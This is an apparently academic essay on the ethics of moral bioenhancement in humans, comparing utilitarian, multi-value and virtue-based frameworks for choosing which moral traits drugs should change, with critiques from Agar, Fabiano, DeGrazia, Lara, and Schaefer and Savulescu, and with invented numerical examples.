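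But Agar objects to the means of enhancement, not the end. He sees nothing incoherent in a treatment that gave us the moral psychology of a great environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, but he doubts that any pill could do it. His argument therefore applies to traits as much as to theories, since a drug that increased only kindness would be as piecemeal as one that increased only impartiality. Fabiano, who recommends starting from traits, accepts a stronger version of this worry, since he thinks many more tendencies are delicately balanced than Agar supposes.

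In a reply to the companion article, Drake objects that Agar recognises only three levels of a moral capacity: deficient, normal and excessive. Empathy varies continuously, so a person in the middle of the range could gain some and still be well within it. A person can also have one unusually strong moral capacity and still judge very well. Drake's example is Desmond Tutu, whose sympathy extended even to the white guards and officers of the apartheid regime. He adds that women have more empathy than men on average and give more to charity. If women's judgement is no worse than men's, raising the average man's empathy to the average woman's level should do no harm.

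These replies work well against the claim that any increase is dangerous, but they are less convincing about drugs. Someone like Tutu has had a lifetime to learn what to do with strong sympathy, and his other capacities developed along with it. Someone who acquired the same sympathy suddenly from a drug would not have had that time. Comparisons between people who differ naturally can show that high empathy is compatible with good judgement, but Agar worries about what happens when one capacity changes suddenly by itself.

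Drake also questions why normal judgement should be the reference point. Agar cannot appeal to normal moral intuitions to settle whether those intuitions are reliable. Ordinary favouritism towards one's own children has far worse consequences than the theft of a dialysis machine, as the 2,815 unvaccinated children illustrate. In a reply that Agar quotes in *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe*, Persson and Savulescu said more bluntly that the normalcy he appeals to "is far from good enough", and noted with disbelief that his example of it was Joseph Stalin.

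Drake's argument depends on judging by consequences, which Agar need not accept. Still, their disagreement helps the case for a theory. Both think moral capacities can be out of proportion, but Agar takes the right proportions from normal people and Drake takes them from results. A designer who wanted to keep people balanced would have to choose one of these standards or find another.

### When an error becomes an instruction

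Philosophers call utilitarianism codifiable because it consists of a rule that, given all the facts, determines which of any two acts is better. Fabiano thinks this is a strength in a moral theory but a weakness in a guide to deep moral enhancement. If the theory is wrong or incomplete, a designer who follows it still gets an answer about which acts are best, and therefore about which dispositions an enhanced person should have, however strange the result. Fabiano imagines people who are extremely efficient at producing well-being and have no other recognisable human trait.

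Virtue ethics has no such rule for conflicts between virtues, and Fabiano thinks this makes an account of the virtues safer to use. A designer who reaches a conflict the account cannot settle has to stop and think. If enhancements tend to be permanent or to lead to further enhancements of the same kind, stopping to think is much better than confidently changing people in the wrong direction. Kantian theories fall somewhere in between. He says they can run into dilemmas they cannot resolve but still give guidance in most situations.

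Kudlek's account of utilitarianism makes the danger more vivid. She says that if moral enhancement would have the best results, a utilitarian must regard it as required, even if it reduced people's freedom or autonomy. The theory would therefore require, and not just permit, a designer who had overlooked the value of freedom to take it away, although Kudlek does not draw this conclusion.

An example with invented numbers shows when it is safer to have no answer. Suppose a clinic can shift people's concern between kindness and honesty, which always add up to 10, and the true moral value of the result is the two multiplied together. People start with 3 of kindness and 7 of honesty, which is worth 21. The best mixture is 5 of each, worth 25. A designer whose theory counts only kindness would choose 10 and 0, which is worth nothing. A designer who cannot weigh kindness against honesty leaves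 everyone at 21. If a theory is either exactly right or as wrong as the kindness-only one, using it is better on average than waiting only if it has more than an 84% chance of being right.

But this result depends on people already being in a fairly good state. If they start with 1 of kindness and 9 of honesty, worth only 9, a 36% chance of being right is enough. Persson and Savulescu think humanity is in a similar position, because people with their present motives may destroy themselves. Fabiano largely agrees, and argues elsewhere in his thesis that deep moral enhancement could reduce many of the most extreme risks. So he cannot treat the lack of an answer as harmless, because it usually leaves things as they are, which he thinks is dangerous.

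The lack of an answer may not lead to caution. The philosopher John Shook, whom Fabiano discusses, expects companies to sell pills for thoughtfulness or willpower whatever philosophers conclude about moral improvement. If we could not tell from an account of the virtues how much willpower was too much, the companies' marketers would probably decide.

A utilitarian could also point out that the rule gives a complete ranking only to someone who knows all the consequences. Since nobody does, a sensible utilitarian would often delay or run a small trial, especially where a mistake might be permanent. This handles uncertainty about the facts well, but it does not help if the theory itself is wrong, because a trial would then measure the wrong thing. In the example, a designer who cared only about kindness would see kindness rise from 3 to 10 and judge the trial a success.

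### Judging by well-being without aiming at it

Utilitarians have long distinguished the standard that makes an act right from the method people should use to decide what to do. R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), contrasted an "archangel", who has superhuman knowledge and no bias, with ordinary people, who lack information and easily deceive themselves. The archangel can work out which act is best on each occasion, but ordinary people will usually do better by relying on firm habits of honesty and loyalty, which they can examine in calmer moments. Peter Railton gave a related example in 1984: Juan travels to see his wife without asking whether the fare would do more good as a donation. Juan can still be a consequentialist if he would try to live differently if he concluded that his way of life was morally indefensible.

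A utilitarian designer can therefore choose ordinary virtues as targets. Someone who calculated the benefits of every lie would sometimes calculate in their own favour, and other people would stop trusting them. A drug that made people reliably honest might produce more well-being than one that made them think constantly about well-being. This also suggests that Kudlek is too quick to say that direct utilitarians are unlikely to support moral enhancement. A direct utilitarian can judge the act of giving someone a drug by its results, even if the recipient will occasionally tell the truth when a lie would have been better.

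The reply answers a good part of Fabiano's objection. The utilitarian no longer has to try to create someone who produces well-being efficiently but has no other human traits, because such a person would probably have few friends and might be dangerous. Fabiano himself says that even a utilitarian would have good practical reasons to be guided by virtues. So for modest changes, a utilitarian might prescribe much the same drug as a designer who started from a list of traits.

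The two approaches would be more likely to diverge as the changes became deeper. Hare's case for ordinary virtues depends on the fact that people lack information and time, and favour themselves. Enhancement might remove some of these weaknesses. If a treatment brought people closer to being Hare's archangels, who have none of them, a utilitarian would have less reason to preserve people's attachment to honesty for its own sake, and the theory's strange ideal agent would again become the aim. If the theory had left out something valuable, ordinary virtues would no longer protect against that mistake.

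Deep moral enhancement might also weaken people's ability to reconsider their habits, by making a useful rule feel like an absolute one. Hare and Railton leave people with that ability, and Juan would change his life if he thought it indefensible. Suppose a drug made everyone so loyal to their promises that they kept them even when breaking them would save lives. Someone would need to notice that the rule was no longer useful, but everyone who might notice could have taken the drug. A utilitarian could respond by making the willingness to revise one's habits another target of enhancement, but that willingness would have to be strong enough to survive the treatment.

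### Theories with more than one value

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross argued that we have several basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return kindnesses, distribute goods justly, help others, improve ourselves, and avoid harming people. He called each a *prima facie* duty, meaning that it binds us unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. He did not think they could all be reduced to producing the most good. Moral enhancement can therefore be built on a single theory that includes several values. Persson and Savulescu take the same approach with fewer values, counting beneficence and justice separately.

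Recognising several values gives some protection against extremes. A follower of Ross would not trade all of people's honesty for kindness, because both duties matter and neither can simply replace the other. Even a rule that gives two values the wrong weights may do much less damage than one that omits a value. In the clinic example, a designer who recognised both traits but gave too much weight to kindness might choose 7 of kindness and 3 of honesty. The result is worth 21, the same as before the treatment, so the treatment would waste money but do no net harm.

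Fabiano's objection to codifiable theories still applies to a theory with several values if it has a fixed formula for combining them. The formula always picks out a best result, and people could get the weights badly wrong. Ross offers no such formula and leaves conflicts between duties to judgement in each case, so a designer who followed him could reach the kind of impasse that Fabiano finds reassuring in an account of the virtues. But that designer would also give up the complete ranking that made a theory attractive.

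Strengthening several motives at once does not solve this problem. Kudlek points out that a person with both more altruism and a stronger sense of justice may feel a stronger conflict when the two disagree. Suppose a doctor has promised her only dose of a medicine to one patient, then meets another who would benefit slightly more. Enhancement would make her care more about both her promise and the second patient, but it would not help her decide who should have the medicine. A utilitarian would tell her to give it to the second patient unless the harm from breaking the promise outweighed the extra benefit. Ross, like most people who start from a list of virtues, would tell her to use her judgement.

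## The case for targeting moral traits

A designer who starts from virtues has to rely on judgement, but gets targets that people have already tried out. Unlike the ideal utilitarian agent, whom nobody has met, honest and generous people are familiar, and everyone has seen some of the good and harm they do.

### From a genetic project to a safety framework

In 2009 the philosopher Mark Walker proposed a Genetic Virtue Project, in which philosophers, psychologists and geneticists would look for genetic changes that help people acquire virtues. *Can We Biotechnologically Construct a Morally Better Human?* (Eberl and Ajibola, 2025) quotes him as hoping "not to make persons virtuous" but to make them better at learning to be. Walker agreed with Aristotle that people become virtuous through habit, and added that some people learn more easily than others. A child with helpful genes would still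 need good parents and years of practice. The proposal is therefore modest, but a child who learns loyalty easily could also learn it from a gang.

James Hughes, another bioethicist, thought the debate had focused too long on whether more of a single trait, such as empathy or intelligence, would be good. In *Moral Enhancement Requires Multiple Virtues* (2015), he pointed out that every theory of virtue, religious or secular, includes several virtues that temper one another. He proposed a set of interdependent virtues and collected research on how drugs, electronic devices or genetic changes might strengthen them. *Morality in a Pill?* (2012), his earlier essay for Unitarian Universalists, gives an example of why one virtue is not enough. The wish to punish cheats can make people angry with the richest 1%, but it can just as easily make them hostile to immigrants and people on welfare.

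Fabiano agrees with Hughes about balance but thinks Hughes's proposal lacks it. Hughes spends much of his article praising niceness. Fabiano replies that in experiments modelled on Stanley Milgram's, in which an authority tells people to hurt a stranger, agreeable people seem more inclined to obey. He also links agreeableness to the rise of totalitarian regimes, though this is a large extrapolation from laboratory experiments. Hughes mentions that intelligence can make up for too much niceness, and self-control for too little, but Fabiano wants much more detail about how the traits affect one another.

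In his thesis and the 2021 article, Fabiano mainly wants to stop deep moral enhancement from ending in catastrophe, whereas Walker and Hughes wanted to help people become good. Fabiano therefore presents virtue theory as a "safety framework", a guide to which changes to develop and how far to take them.

### Five requirements

The first of Fabiano's five requirements is practical robustness, the ability to avoid catastrophic recommendations even when the moral assumptions are wrong. He thinks virtue theory does well on this requirement because people who disagree about why honesty is good can still support a drug that makes people more honest.

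To be empirically adequate, the framework has to fit what scientists know about moral psychology, and its traits should be ones that technology could plausibly change. Fabiano cites the philosophers William Casebeer and Patricia Churchland, who reason that if human morality consisted mainly of maximising well-being or following rules, a specialised area of the brain would probably handle most moral thinking. Instead, moral thinking involves widely separated areas that also handle emotion, memory and perception. People become much worse at following moral rules after damage to the areas that pick out morally important cues or produce the matching emotions. Fabiano concludes that virtue theory, which emphasises having the right response in each situation, describes people better than its rivals do.

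That is probably true as a description, but a utilitarian such as R. M. Hare could accept it. The evidence shows where people start from, and designers can disagree about what to do about that. The sociologist Steve Fuller, in *Transhumanism as the Heir of Ethical Modernism*, rejects the idea that we should lower our moral aspirations to suit human psychology. He wants us to become people who can live up to the correct principles. If Fuller is right, a poor fit between a theory and the human brain is a reason to change the brain.

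The requirement of correct balance comes from Aristotle, who held that a virtue lies between too much and too little. Courage, for example, lies between rashness and cowardice. Fabiano adds that the right amount of one trait depends on the others. Slightly too much courage may do little harm in someone with too little ambition, but be dangerous in someone with too much ambition. A designer who checked each increase against several other traits might notice a runaway change early. As with Steve's pills, the check has to come from someone who has not taken the drug, or from a measurement.

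Fabiano uses "preservation of identity" to mean keeping enough of the memories, intentions and values that connect a person to their earlier self. He also wants humanity's distant descendants to keep some connection with us. A designer who considers only what we want more of in the future may overlook who will be left to judge whether it was worth having. If the designer's values were mistaken, the people who could have noticed might no longer exist. This is one of Fabiano's better arguments, and it applies to any designer, whatever their moral theory.

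The last requirement is to consider social effects. A population of more altruistic people might be easier for selfish people to exploit, so Fabiano wants to keep people willing to punish cheats. He also notes that most markets depend on competitors not coordinating. If a pill made the owners of rival companies more cooperative, they might fix prices.

A utilitarian designer could adopt all five requirements as precautions. A reply to the 2021 article raises a related objection that analysing enhancement as a change in traits, as Fabiano does, already commits one to a virtue-theoretic framework. If so, the requirements are a less neutral test than they appear, since an approach that starts from traits is bound to do well when judged on the balance between them. Fabiano could answer that any account of enhancement has to consider traits, because a drug can change how someone tends to feel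 or behave, and anyone who wants to improve people with drugs needs to know which tendencies are worth having. This seems right, but it means that utilitarians also need an account of traits and would disagree with Fabiano mainly about how to rank the results.

### Jim's choice in numbers

Jim's cooperation pill illustrates the requirement of balance. Fabiano supposes that Jim has a strong sense of justice as well as a strong wish to cooperate, and that the pill might lead him to accept very unequal outcomes. In an example with invented figures, Jim is arranging the irrigation of three farms, none of them his own. One plan gives each farmer 10 units of well-being, and the other gives them 30, 5 and 0. The second produces more in total, 35 units against 30, but a sense of fairness favours the first.

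Let *c* be the weight that Jim gives to the total, and *f* the weight he gives to the gap between the farmer who gains most and the one who gains least. He chooses the plan with the higher score:

score = *c* × total − *f* × gap

The gap is 0 under the first plan and 30 under the second.

| Jim's motives | *c* | *f* | Score of 10, 10, 10 | Score of 30, 5, 0 | His choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
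| Before the pill | 1 | 0.3 | 30 | 26 | Equal |
| Concern for the total doubled | 2 | 0.3 | 60 | 61 | Unequal |
| Concern for fairness halved | 1 | 0.15 | 30 | 30.5 | Unequal |
| Both doubled | 2 | 0.6 | 60 | 52 | Equal |

In the second row, Jim cares about fairness as much as before, but it no longer determines what he does. A researcher who tested only his sense of fairness would report that the pill had not changed it. To find the change, the researcher would have to make Jim choose between fairness and a larger total, a test that someone concerned with balance would think to run. The last row shows how strengthening both motives can preserve the balance. Jim makes the same choice as before, though he might now give up more of his own time for the farmers.

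Too much fairness can be just as bad. If a different pill raised *f* to 3 and left *c* at 1, Jim would prefer a plan that gave the farmers 9 each (a score of 27) to one that gave them 14, 12 and 10 (a score of 24). He would make all three worse off for the sake of equality.

None of this shows whether the equal or the unequal plan is better. Someone who judges the pill by its effect on traits can see that it has changed the balance between two good motives, but needs another reason to call the change good or bad. Fabiano partly leaves the decision to Jim. If Jim cares more about the total than about how people share it, and knowingly gives up some of his egalitarianism, his later self will fit his plans and values better than if he had done nothing. That is a reasonable answer if only Jim's character is at stake, but the farmer who gets nothing may find it less reasonable, and so may other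 people if half the country takes the pill.

### Whether evidence limits the damage

Fabiano's central argument is that an abstract theory has fewer practical constraints than an account based on evidence, so it can be more drastically wrong. A philosopher can describe an ideal agent without knowing whether anyone like that has ever lived. Designers have less room for error if they keep to traits that psychologists have measured in real people, because people with those traits already exist and others have lived alongside them.

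But this protection depends on staying within the range that researchers have observed. On a hypothetical cooperativeness scale where scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about one person in 44 would score above 70. If a drug moved one man from 50 to 70, psychologists could study people with similar scores to estimate the effects. If everyone took it, each person would still resemble people already observed, but nobody has observed a society with an average score of 70. At 100, researchers would lack evidence even about individuals, because only about one person in 3.5 million would score that high.

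Fabiano's argument is weakest for the changes he most wants to make safe, because deep moral enhancement can push a whole population outside its normal range. The argument still gives a good reason to prefer small steps and to try a change in a few people first. The designer could then measure the new range before going further, which is harder if the target is an ideal nobody has come near.

Whether Fabiano is right to prefer no answer to a wrong one depends on how much harm the delay does and whether mistakes can be undone. Suppose a target has a 70% chance of being right, and using it will do 10 units of good if it is right and 20 units of permanent harm if it is wrong. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 unit on average. If ten years of research would settle the question, and nobody would use a target known to be wrong, waiting is worth 7 units minus the harm from the delay.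 Waiting is then better if that harm is less than 6 units. If people could undo a mistake after losing only 2 units, acting at once would be worth 6.4 units, and waiting would be better only if the delay did less than 0.6 units of harm.

These invented figures support Fabiano's view that irreversible changes call for more patience. But if nobody does the research, or if it cannot settle the question, delay does harm and brings no benefit. That harm could be large, given the dangers that worry Persson and Savulescu, and Fabiano rejects a strict preference for education and politics because nobody knows that these will be enough. He adds that human biology will change even without moral enhancement, because people are still evolving, largely through their choice of partners. He thinks that some past moral progress came about in this way. This is a fair reply to anyone who regards present human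 nature as untouched, but it adds little to the case for urgency, because evolution takes many generations and a nuclear war could happen next year.

Superficial enhancement would avoid most of the danger. Fabiano accepts this but objects that such enhancement would not solve the problems that led people to propose moral enhancement, and would have little advantage over ordinary moral education. This objection may be too pessimistic, since a drug that helped violent offenders control their tempers could be worth having even if it did not reduce the threat from nuclear weapons.

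### Who decides which traits are good

Fabiano plans to start with widely admired traits and use a theory of the good only in hard cases. This works well for honesty, at least up to a point, because people with very different theories all have reason to want it. It works less well for Jim, whose case is hard because two desirable motives conflict. Most deep changes are likely to produce cases like Jim's, since people have little experience of extreme amounts of any trait.

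Psychological evidence can't settle such cases. Social value orientation, the measure that Fabiano rates highest as a basis for a framework, covers spiteful and sadistic preferences as well as generous ones, and a person can be reliably spiteful. Fabiano therefore says that anyone using the measure has to "add in the moral facts". He relies on a strong intuition that sadism is bad and cooperation is good, and proposes to judge less obvious preferences by their effects on society. Utilitarians also judge traits by their effects, although Fabiano would count effects besides well-being.

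Fabrice Jotterand made a broader version of this complaint in *“Virtue Engineering” and Moral Agency* (2011). He distinguishes moral capacity from moral content and argues that manipulating people's emotions affects only the capacity. A drug might make someone more sympathetic without changing their beliefs about who deserves sympathy or what to do about it. Fabiano replies that beliefs about morality also arise in the brain, so a combination of treatments could in principle change even a person's conception of the good. His example is courage, which might require drugs for anxiety and low mood as well as practice in moderately risky situations where courage is rewarded. But Jotterand also complains that enthusiasts for enhancement say nothing about the nature of the morality they want to promote. That complaint is more pressing if treatments can change people's conception of the good, because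 somebody would have to choose the new conception.

Existing lists of virtues differ on which traits to include. Hughes notes that religious lists conflict, and that some contain virtues many people no longer recognise. He also describes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of five basic moral intuitions. Two are widely popular: that we should not hurt people and that we should not cheat. The other three favour deferring to authority, putting one's own family and tribe first, and avoiding spiritual pollution. Hughes thinks these three help to explain why some people feel that homosexuality or interracial marriage is wrong, and he expects liberals to want to suppress some of these feelings. A conservative designer using the same list might want to strengthen them.

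Hughes looks for common ground in self-control, which every system of virtues includes. It's a sensible place to start, since people who can't control themselves often fail by their own standards, but self-control also helps a terrorist stick to a plan.

Fabiano's examples show how easily contestable values can enter a set of moral traits. He tentatively suggests that if the goal is to modernise developing countries faster, it might make sense to increase both individualism and trust there, because richer countries tend to have more of each. He also allows that a country's existing traits might be a reason not to adopt modern institutions at all. But the correlation between wealth and individualism may exist partly because wealth makes people individualistic. And people who think they owe a great deal to their extended family could reasonably see more individualism as a moral decline.

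Fabiano recognises that societies could use moral enhancement to enforce bad norms. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count the end of prohibitions on homosexuality and on sex outside marriage as moral progress, and Fabiano grants that a drug could have made such prohibitions easier to enforce. He answers that a virtue framework would rule this out, and proposes to enhance liberty as a virtue by making people more tolerant of outsiders and their ideas. But none of his five requirements concerns tolerance. A government could meet most of them while making its citizens more chaste and obedient, as long as the changes were gradual, balanced and based on excellent psychology. To exclude that programme, Fabiano needs a moral claim about the value of liberty, which many people would accept but which does not come from the evidence about traits.

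Hughes has a more practical worry about who would use the technology. He expects that societies will one day be able to "fix" political dissidents and heretics, as Soviet psychiatrists tried to do. A government with that aim could probably achieve it using either a list of virtues or a moral theory.

### Cheats and institutions

The requirement to consider social effects led Fabiano to recommend that altruistic people remain able to punish those who exploit them. Jon Rueda objects to this in *Enhancing Virtue without Becoming Ned Flanders?* (2021), whose title refers to the relentlessly kind neighbour in *The Simpsons*. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that morally enhanced people would be easy to deceive. He also argues that well-designed institutions, rather than the character of fellow citizens, should restrain free-riders, people who benefit from others' cooperation without contributing.

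Within a country, Rueda is probably right that institutions should do the punishing. A tax office can deal with tax evasion better than angry neighbours can, and it gives kind people less reason to become harsh. But institutions also depend on people's motives. Citizens have to be willing to pay for the tax office, and its staff have to refuse bribes. If a pill made everybody so forgiving that they stopped minding tax evasion, the office might soon lose its funding. So the designer would still need to preserve some disapproval of cheats, though much less than if people had to punish them personally.

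Rueda's answer is less helpful for problems between countries. No world government can force a powerful state to cut its emissions or give up its weapons, and Fabiano proposes moral enhancement largely to solve such problems. Better treaties and inspections would help, but governments have to want them first. Moral enhancement might do the most good by making voters and leaders more willing to create such institutions. That would require people to trust foreigners more without becoming indifferent to broken promises.

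### Whether a better person is still the same person

Replies to Fabiano paid most attention to the requirement that enhancement preserve identity. This is the subject of both *Identity, Virtue Theory, and the Death of Moral Enhancement* (Battisti and Bina, 2021) and *Moral Enhancement Frameworks and Narrative Identity* (Alonso Fernández, 2021). Fabiano argues that enhancing virtue is likely to preserve identity because the two are closely connected. Some of his evidence comes from studies in which people judged that moral decline changes who someone is more than moral improvement does. He also uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Plato, which holds that a person can act virtuously only as a unified self. He reasons that if virtue depends on this unity, nobody can become more virtuous by losing it.

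The reasoning confuses having a unified character with keeping the same one. Suppose a selfish gambler takes a drug and wakes up as a devoted nurse, with all her desires in harmony. She may be more unified than before but have almost nothing in common with the gambler. Fabiano discusses a similar case, in which a drug gives a psychopath a fully working moral sense. He suggests that psychopaths may lack an integrated self already, but he accepts that the treatment might disrupt identity and that most people would still welcome it. His framework is meant to take such losses into account, and he does not claim that identity matters more than everything else.

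Parker Crutchfield draws a more alarming conclusion in *Moral Enhancement Can Kill*. He cites evidence that moral traits constitute personal identity, and argues that a drug that changes them could, under conditions he does not consider far-fetched, end the existence of the person who takes it. This turns Fabiano's connection between morality and identity into an argument against enhancement, because the more closely identity depends on moral traits, the riskier it is to change them. But the evidence may not show that a person ceases to exist when his moral traits change. People who say that a man is "not the same person" after a change of character may mean only that he has changed a great deal, and they would probably not say that he had died.

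Another reply to the 2021 article argues that enhancing virtues could damage identity because of how technology brings the change about. It relies partly on a distinction between active and passive methods, which the *Neuroethics* symposium on Focquaert and Schermer explains with two medical treatments. Cognitive behavioural therapy is active because it works only if the patient makes an effort over time. Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, is passive and needs little effort from the patient. Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer think passive methods are more likely to produce radical or concealed changes, leaving someone with traits that do not fit the rest of their personality. They regard drugs as a middle case, since a patient can notice the effects and decide whether to continue.

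This gives designers practical guidance. Fabiano focuses on which traits to change, but how quickly they change and how much the person takes part may matter just as much for identity. A man who became calmer over two years of therapy and low doses of a drug would have had many chances to check whether he still felt like himself, and to stop if he didn't. This safeguard is weaker for the changes Fabiano fears most, because a drug that alters what someone values may also alter how they judge its effects.

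### Virtue without practice

The same reply relies on Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by habituation, repeatedly doing the right thing until it becomes part of their character. Eberl and Ajibola develop this into an objection to relying on biotechnology. For Aristotle, virtue also requires prudence, the ability to work out what to do and to do it for the right reasons. People develop prudence by facing moral conflicts and making choices. A drug can change an emotion, but Eberl and Ajibola argue that it cannot develop a person's prudence for them, so it cannot produce virtue on its own.

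In *Two Internal Critiques for Theists Who Oppose Moral Enhancement*, Brummett and Crutchfield use "process virtue" for the view that intrinsically valuable virtue can come only from a specific process and not from a biotechnological shortcut. They argue that this view is hard to reconcile with traditional belief in God, who is supposed to be morally perfect without ever having struggled to become so. The argument applies only to religious believers, not to an Aristotelian without such beliefs, and a believer might reply that what is true of God need not be true of human beings.

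Wang (2025), in *Moral Bioenhancement and Virtue Ethics*, replies more generally that even for Aristotle, the purpose of moral development is a flourishing life, so habituation may be valuable only because it reliably produces stable virtues. If a drug could produce the same virtues, and the person endorsed them on reflection, it is unclear what would be missing. Wang also doubts that traditional methods respect people's reasoning any better than drugs do. Parents and religious teachers often tell children exactly what to believe and feel, whereas a drug that reduces impulsiveness leaves its users to decide how to use their self-control.

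Wang's argument fits Fabiano's view, since Fabiano defines virtues by what they lead to and so has no reason to care how a person acquired them. But people may still need practice to become virtuous. Honest people have learnt, often by getting it wrong, how to tell a friend that his business is failing and when to wait before telling him. A pill that made someone hate lying would not teach them this, and it might make them tactless for a while. Even a utilitarian, who does not value habituation for its own sake, would count these results as bad.

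The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Walker wanted only to make people better learners, and Fabiano's method for developing courage includes exposure to real risks. Eberl and Ajibola accept that biotechnology might help people who already want to do the right thing but fail to do it through weakness of will. Wang thinks this concession could go further. In Wang's view, Earp and colleagues' proposal to strengthen people's control over empathy, rather than empathy itself, fits Aristotle well because it supports the practical wisdom he thought virtue required. A woman who is too frightened to report her employer's fraud might take a drug of this kind, think about the matter calmly, and decide for herself whether to report it, but she would still have to learn from what happened next.

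## Choosing targets without settling on a theory

A designer does not need to know whether a frightened woman ought to report her employer's fraud to give her a drug that helps her think calmly about it. Some philosophers have looked for other targets that do not require deciding which moral theory is correct. The designer might treat only defects that every sensible moral view condemns, or improve people's reasoning and leave the conclusions to them. The designer might also weigh several theories by how plausible they seem, or change people in small steps that they can undo. All these approaches rest on assumptions, and they fail in different ways when those assumptions are false.

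### Defects that everyone condemns

The philosopher David DeGrazia argued in 2014 that moral disagreement is as much a problem for schools as for anyone designing a drug for moral enhancement. Teachers deal with it by keeping to values that hardly anyone disputes, such as civility and respect for differences. Criminal law similarly punishes theft and murder but not a failure to give to charity. DeGrazia wants governments to follow the same rule for moral enhancement and support only changes that count as improvements under all reasonable moral views.

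He admits that it is very hard to define "reasonable" without begging the question, so he relies mainly on examples. Socialism, libertarianism and moral conservatism count as reasonable, as do utilitarian, Kantian, virtue-based and feminist theories that treat people as moral equals. Neo-Nazism and the Taliban's view of women do not. He thinks reasonable views overlap a good deal, largely because people can agree on many of the ways moral motives and understanding go wrong. His list of eleven defects includes antisocial personality disorder, sadism, weakness of will, impulsive violence, serious prejudice against outsiders, and unwillingness to compromise when refusing hurts everyone. Governments might fund research into treatments for these defects and encourage, or possibly even require, people to take them. Adults choosing for themselves and parents choosing for their children could go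 further. A progressive might want more compassion for the needy, and a conservative might want a stronger sense of personal responsibility.

The undisputed defects on DeGrazia's list are mostly extreme. Few people are sadists, and curing them all would do little about the global problems that worry Persson and Savulescu. It is harder to agree on the defects whose correction might help with those problems. A nationalist and a supporter of open borders can both condemn prejudice against outsiders but disagree about whether strict immigration limits are an example. DeGrazia also lists an inability to focus on unpleasant realities, and one of his examples is the worst conditions on factory farms, which many otherwise reasonable people do not regard as a moral problem.

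Schaefer points out that people who agree on a trait such as altruism or justice tend to disagree once a designer has to say what it consists of and how much of it people should have. In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) add that people could arguably hope to improve most in the controversial areas. Treating only the agreed defects would therefore leave most of the original project undone, but it could still be well worth doing because weak will and violent impulses are common and cause plenty of misery.

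Lara (2017), in *Ethical Requisites for Neuroenhancement of Moral Motivation*, seeks agreement on three tests that a treatment should pass, rather than on a list of defects. The first is whether the treatment makes people who are safe from some profound harm better able to imagine themselves in the place of those who suffer it, and to decide accordingly. The second is whether it leads to fewer situations in which many people suffer profound harm. The third is whether it respects the person's autonomy and identity. Lara argues that utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists could accept all three. Utilitarians already care about harm, and he notes that even Charles Fried, who defends absolute moral prohibitions, thought it fanatical to insist on one when killing an innocent person might save a whole nation. Utilitarians who follow Mill can also give weight to autonomy.

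Lara applies the tests to four imaginary patients. Ann, a philosophy professor who often fails to act on her own conclusions, takes a drug that makes her less impulsive. The drug passes, though Lara adds that it could make a bad person worse by helping them suppress an impulse to help somebody. Treatment for Paul's violent temper also passes, at least if doctors reserve it for exceptional cases like his. Peter wants to be more generous and takes the hormone oxytocin, which may fail the first two tests because it can make people favour their own group and trust cheats. Andrea exploits others and takes an antidepressant that is supposed to make her fairer. Lara passes it, but partly because he reverses the result of an experiment by Molly Crockett's team, which found that people rejected more unfair offers when their serotonin was lower. Designers who agree on the tests can still misjudge a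 treatment if they have the facts wrong.

Lara deliberately left "profound" vague so that the theories could agree, and he hopes later research will set the threshold. Research can measure how much harm a treatment prevents, but it can't show how much harm counts as profound. The tests can also conflict. DeGrazia imagines a brain implant that changes a man's mind whenever he intends to commit rape. The implant would prevent terrible harm but remove part of his freedom, and DeGrazia thinks this would be no great loss. Harris, who wrote that he would not wish "to sacrifice freedom for survival", might well object. Both could accept Lara's three tests and still disagree about the implant, because Lara doesn't rank the tests.

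Relying on agreement is most dangerous when everybody shares the same mistake. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and in 1950 socialists, conservatives, utilitarians and Kantians might all have agreed that it was a defect. Excluding unreasonable views could make such a mistake harder to notice, because the few people who objected would probably have seemed unreasonable at the time. The damage is limited because removing a supposed defect usually makes people more like the majority, rather than like the strange ideal agent of a single theory, but nearly all of it would fall on the minority who were "cured".

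### Better reasoning

Schaefer and Savulescu try to avoid depending on current moral opinion. They want to make people more reliable, meaning more likely to reach correct moral conclusions, whatever those turn out to be. They borrow the idea of a competent judge from a 1951 article by the philosopher John Rawls. We identify such a judge by their abilities rather than their verdicts, because judging people's reliability by their verdicts would require already knowing which verdicts were right.

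Schaefer and Savulescu list six capacities: logical competence, conceptual understanding, knowledge of the relevant facts, openness to changing one's mind, empathy, and avoidance of bias. Suppose someone believes that all corrupt politicians should be punished, however mild the corruption, that his favourite senator is mildly corrupt, and that she should not be punished. Logical competence lets him see that he has to give up one of these beliefs. A good memory and a feel for evidence help him decide whether the senator really took a bribe. Empathy helps him understand better what punishment would be like for her. Without openness to changing his mind, he might notice the contradiction and do nothing about it.

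The list is not completely neutral, although Schaefer and Savulescu try to make it so. They choose empathy instead of sympathy because sympathy normally includes a wish to relieve suffering, which would build in a moral view. Including empathy still assumes that other people's experiences matter to moral questions. Nearly everyone accepts that, but a strict believer in divine commands might think it irrelevant how a punishment feels. Some believers also consider openness to abandoning their faith a fault. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that even dogmatic religions depend on openness to win converts. This is true, but it may not persuade people who already believe.

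Bias is a more serious difficulty. Schaefer and Savulescu first define it as taking irrelevant factors into account in a moral judgment, which requires a view about what is relevant. They accept that people disagree about whether favouring one's fellow citizens is a bias or a fair priority. As an alternative, they suggest counting something as a bias only if the person judging thinks it irrelevant. This definition is neutral, but it implies that a convinced racist, who thinks race matters, is not biased. Schaefer and Savulescu believe that convinced racists are now relatively rare and that racism more often influences people against their own principles. But a treatment based on the neutral definition would not correct anyone who sincerely believes that foreigners matter less, and such people are not rare. Like DeGrazia's approach, the procedural approach therefore either takes a side on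 partiality or leaves much of it unaddressed.

These assumptions are still much weaker than a whole moral theory, and utilitarians and Kantians already use most of the six capacities when they argue with each other. More worryingly, people with bad moral premises may reason their way to worse conclusions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to return Jim, a runaway slave, to his owner, but sympathy stops him. If Huck had reasoned more consistently, or had a stronger will, he might have turned Jim in.

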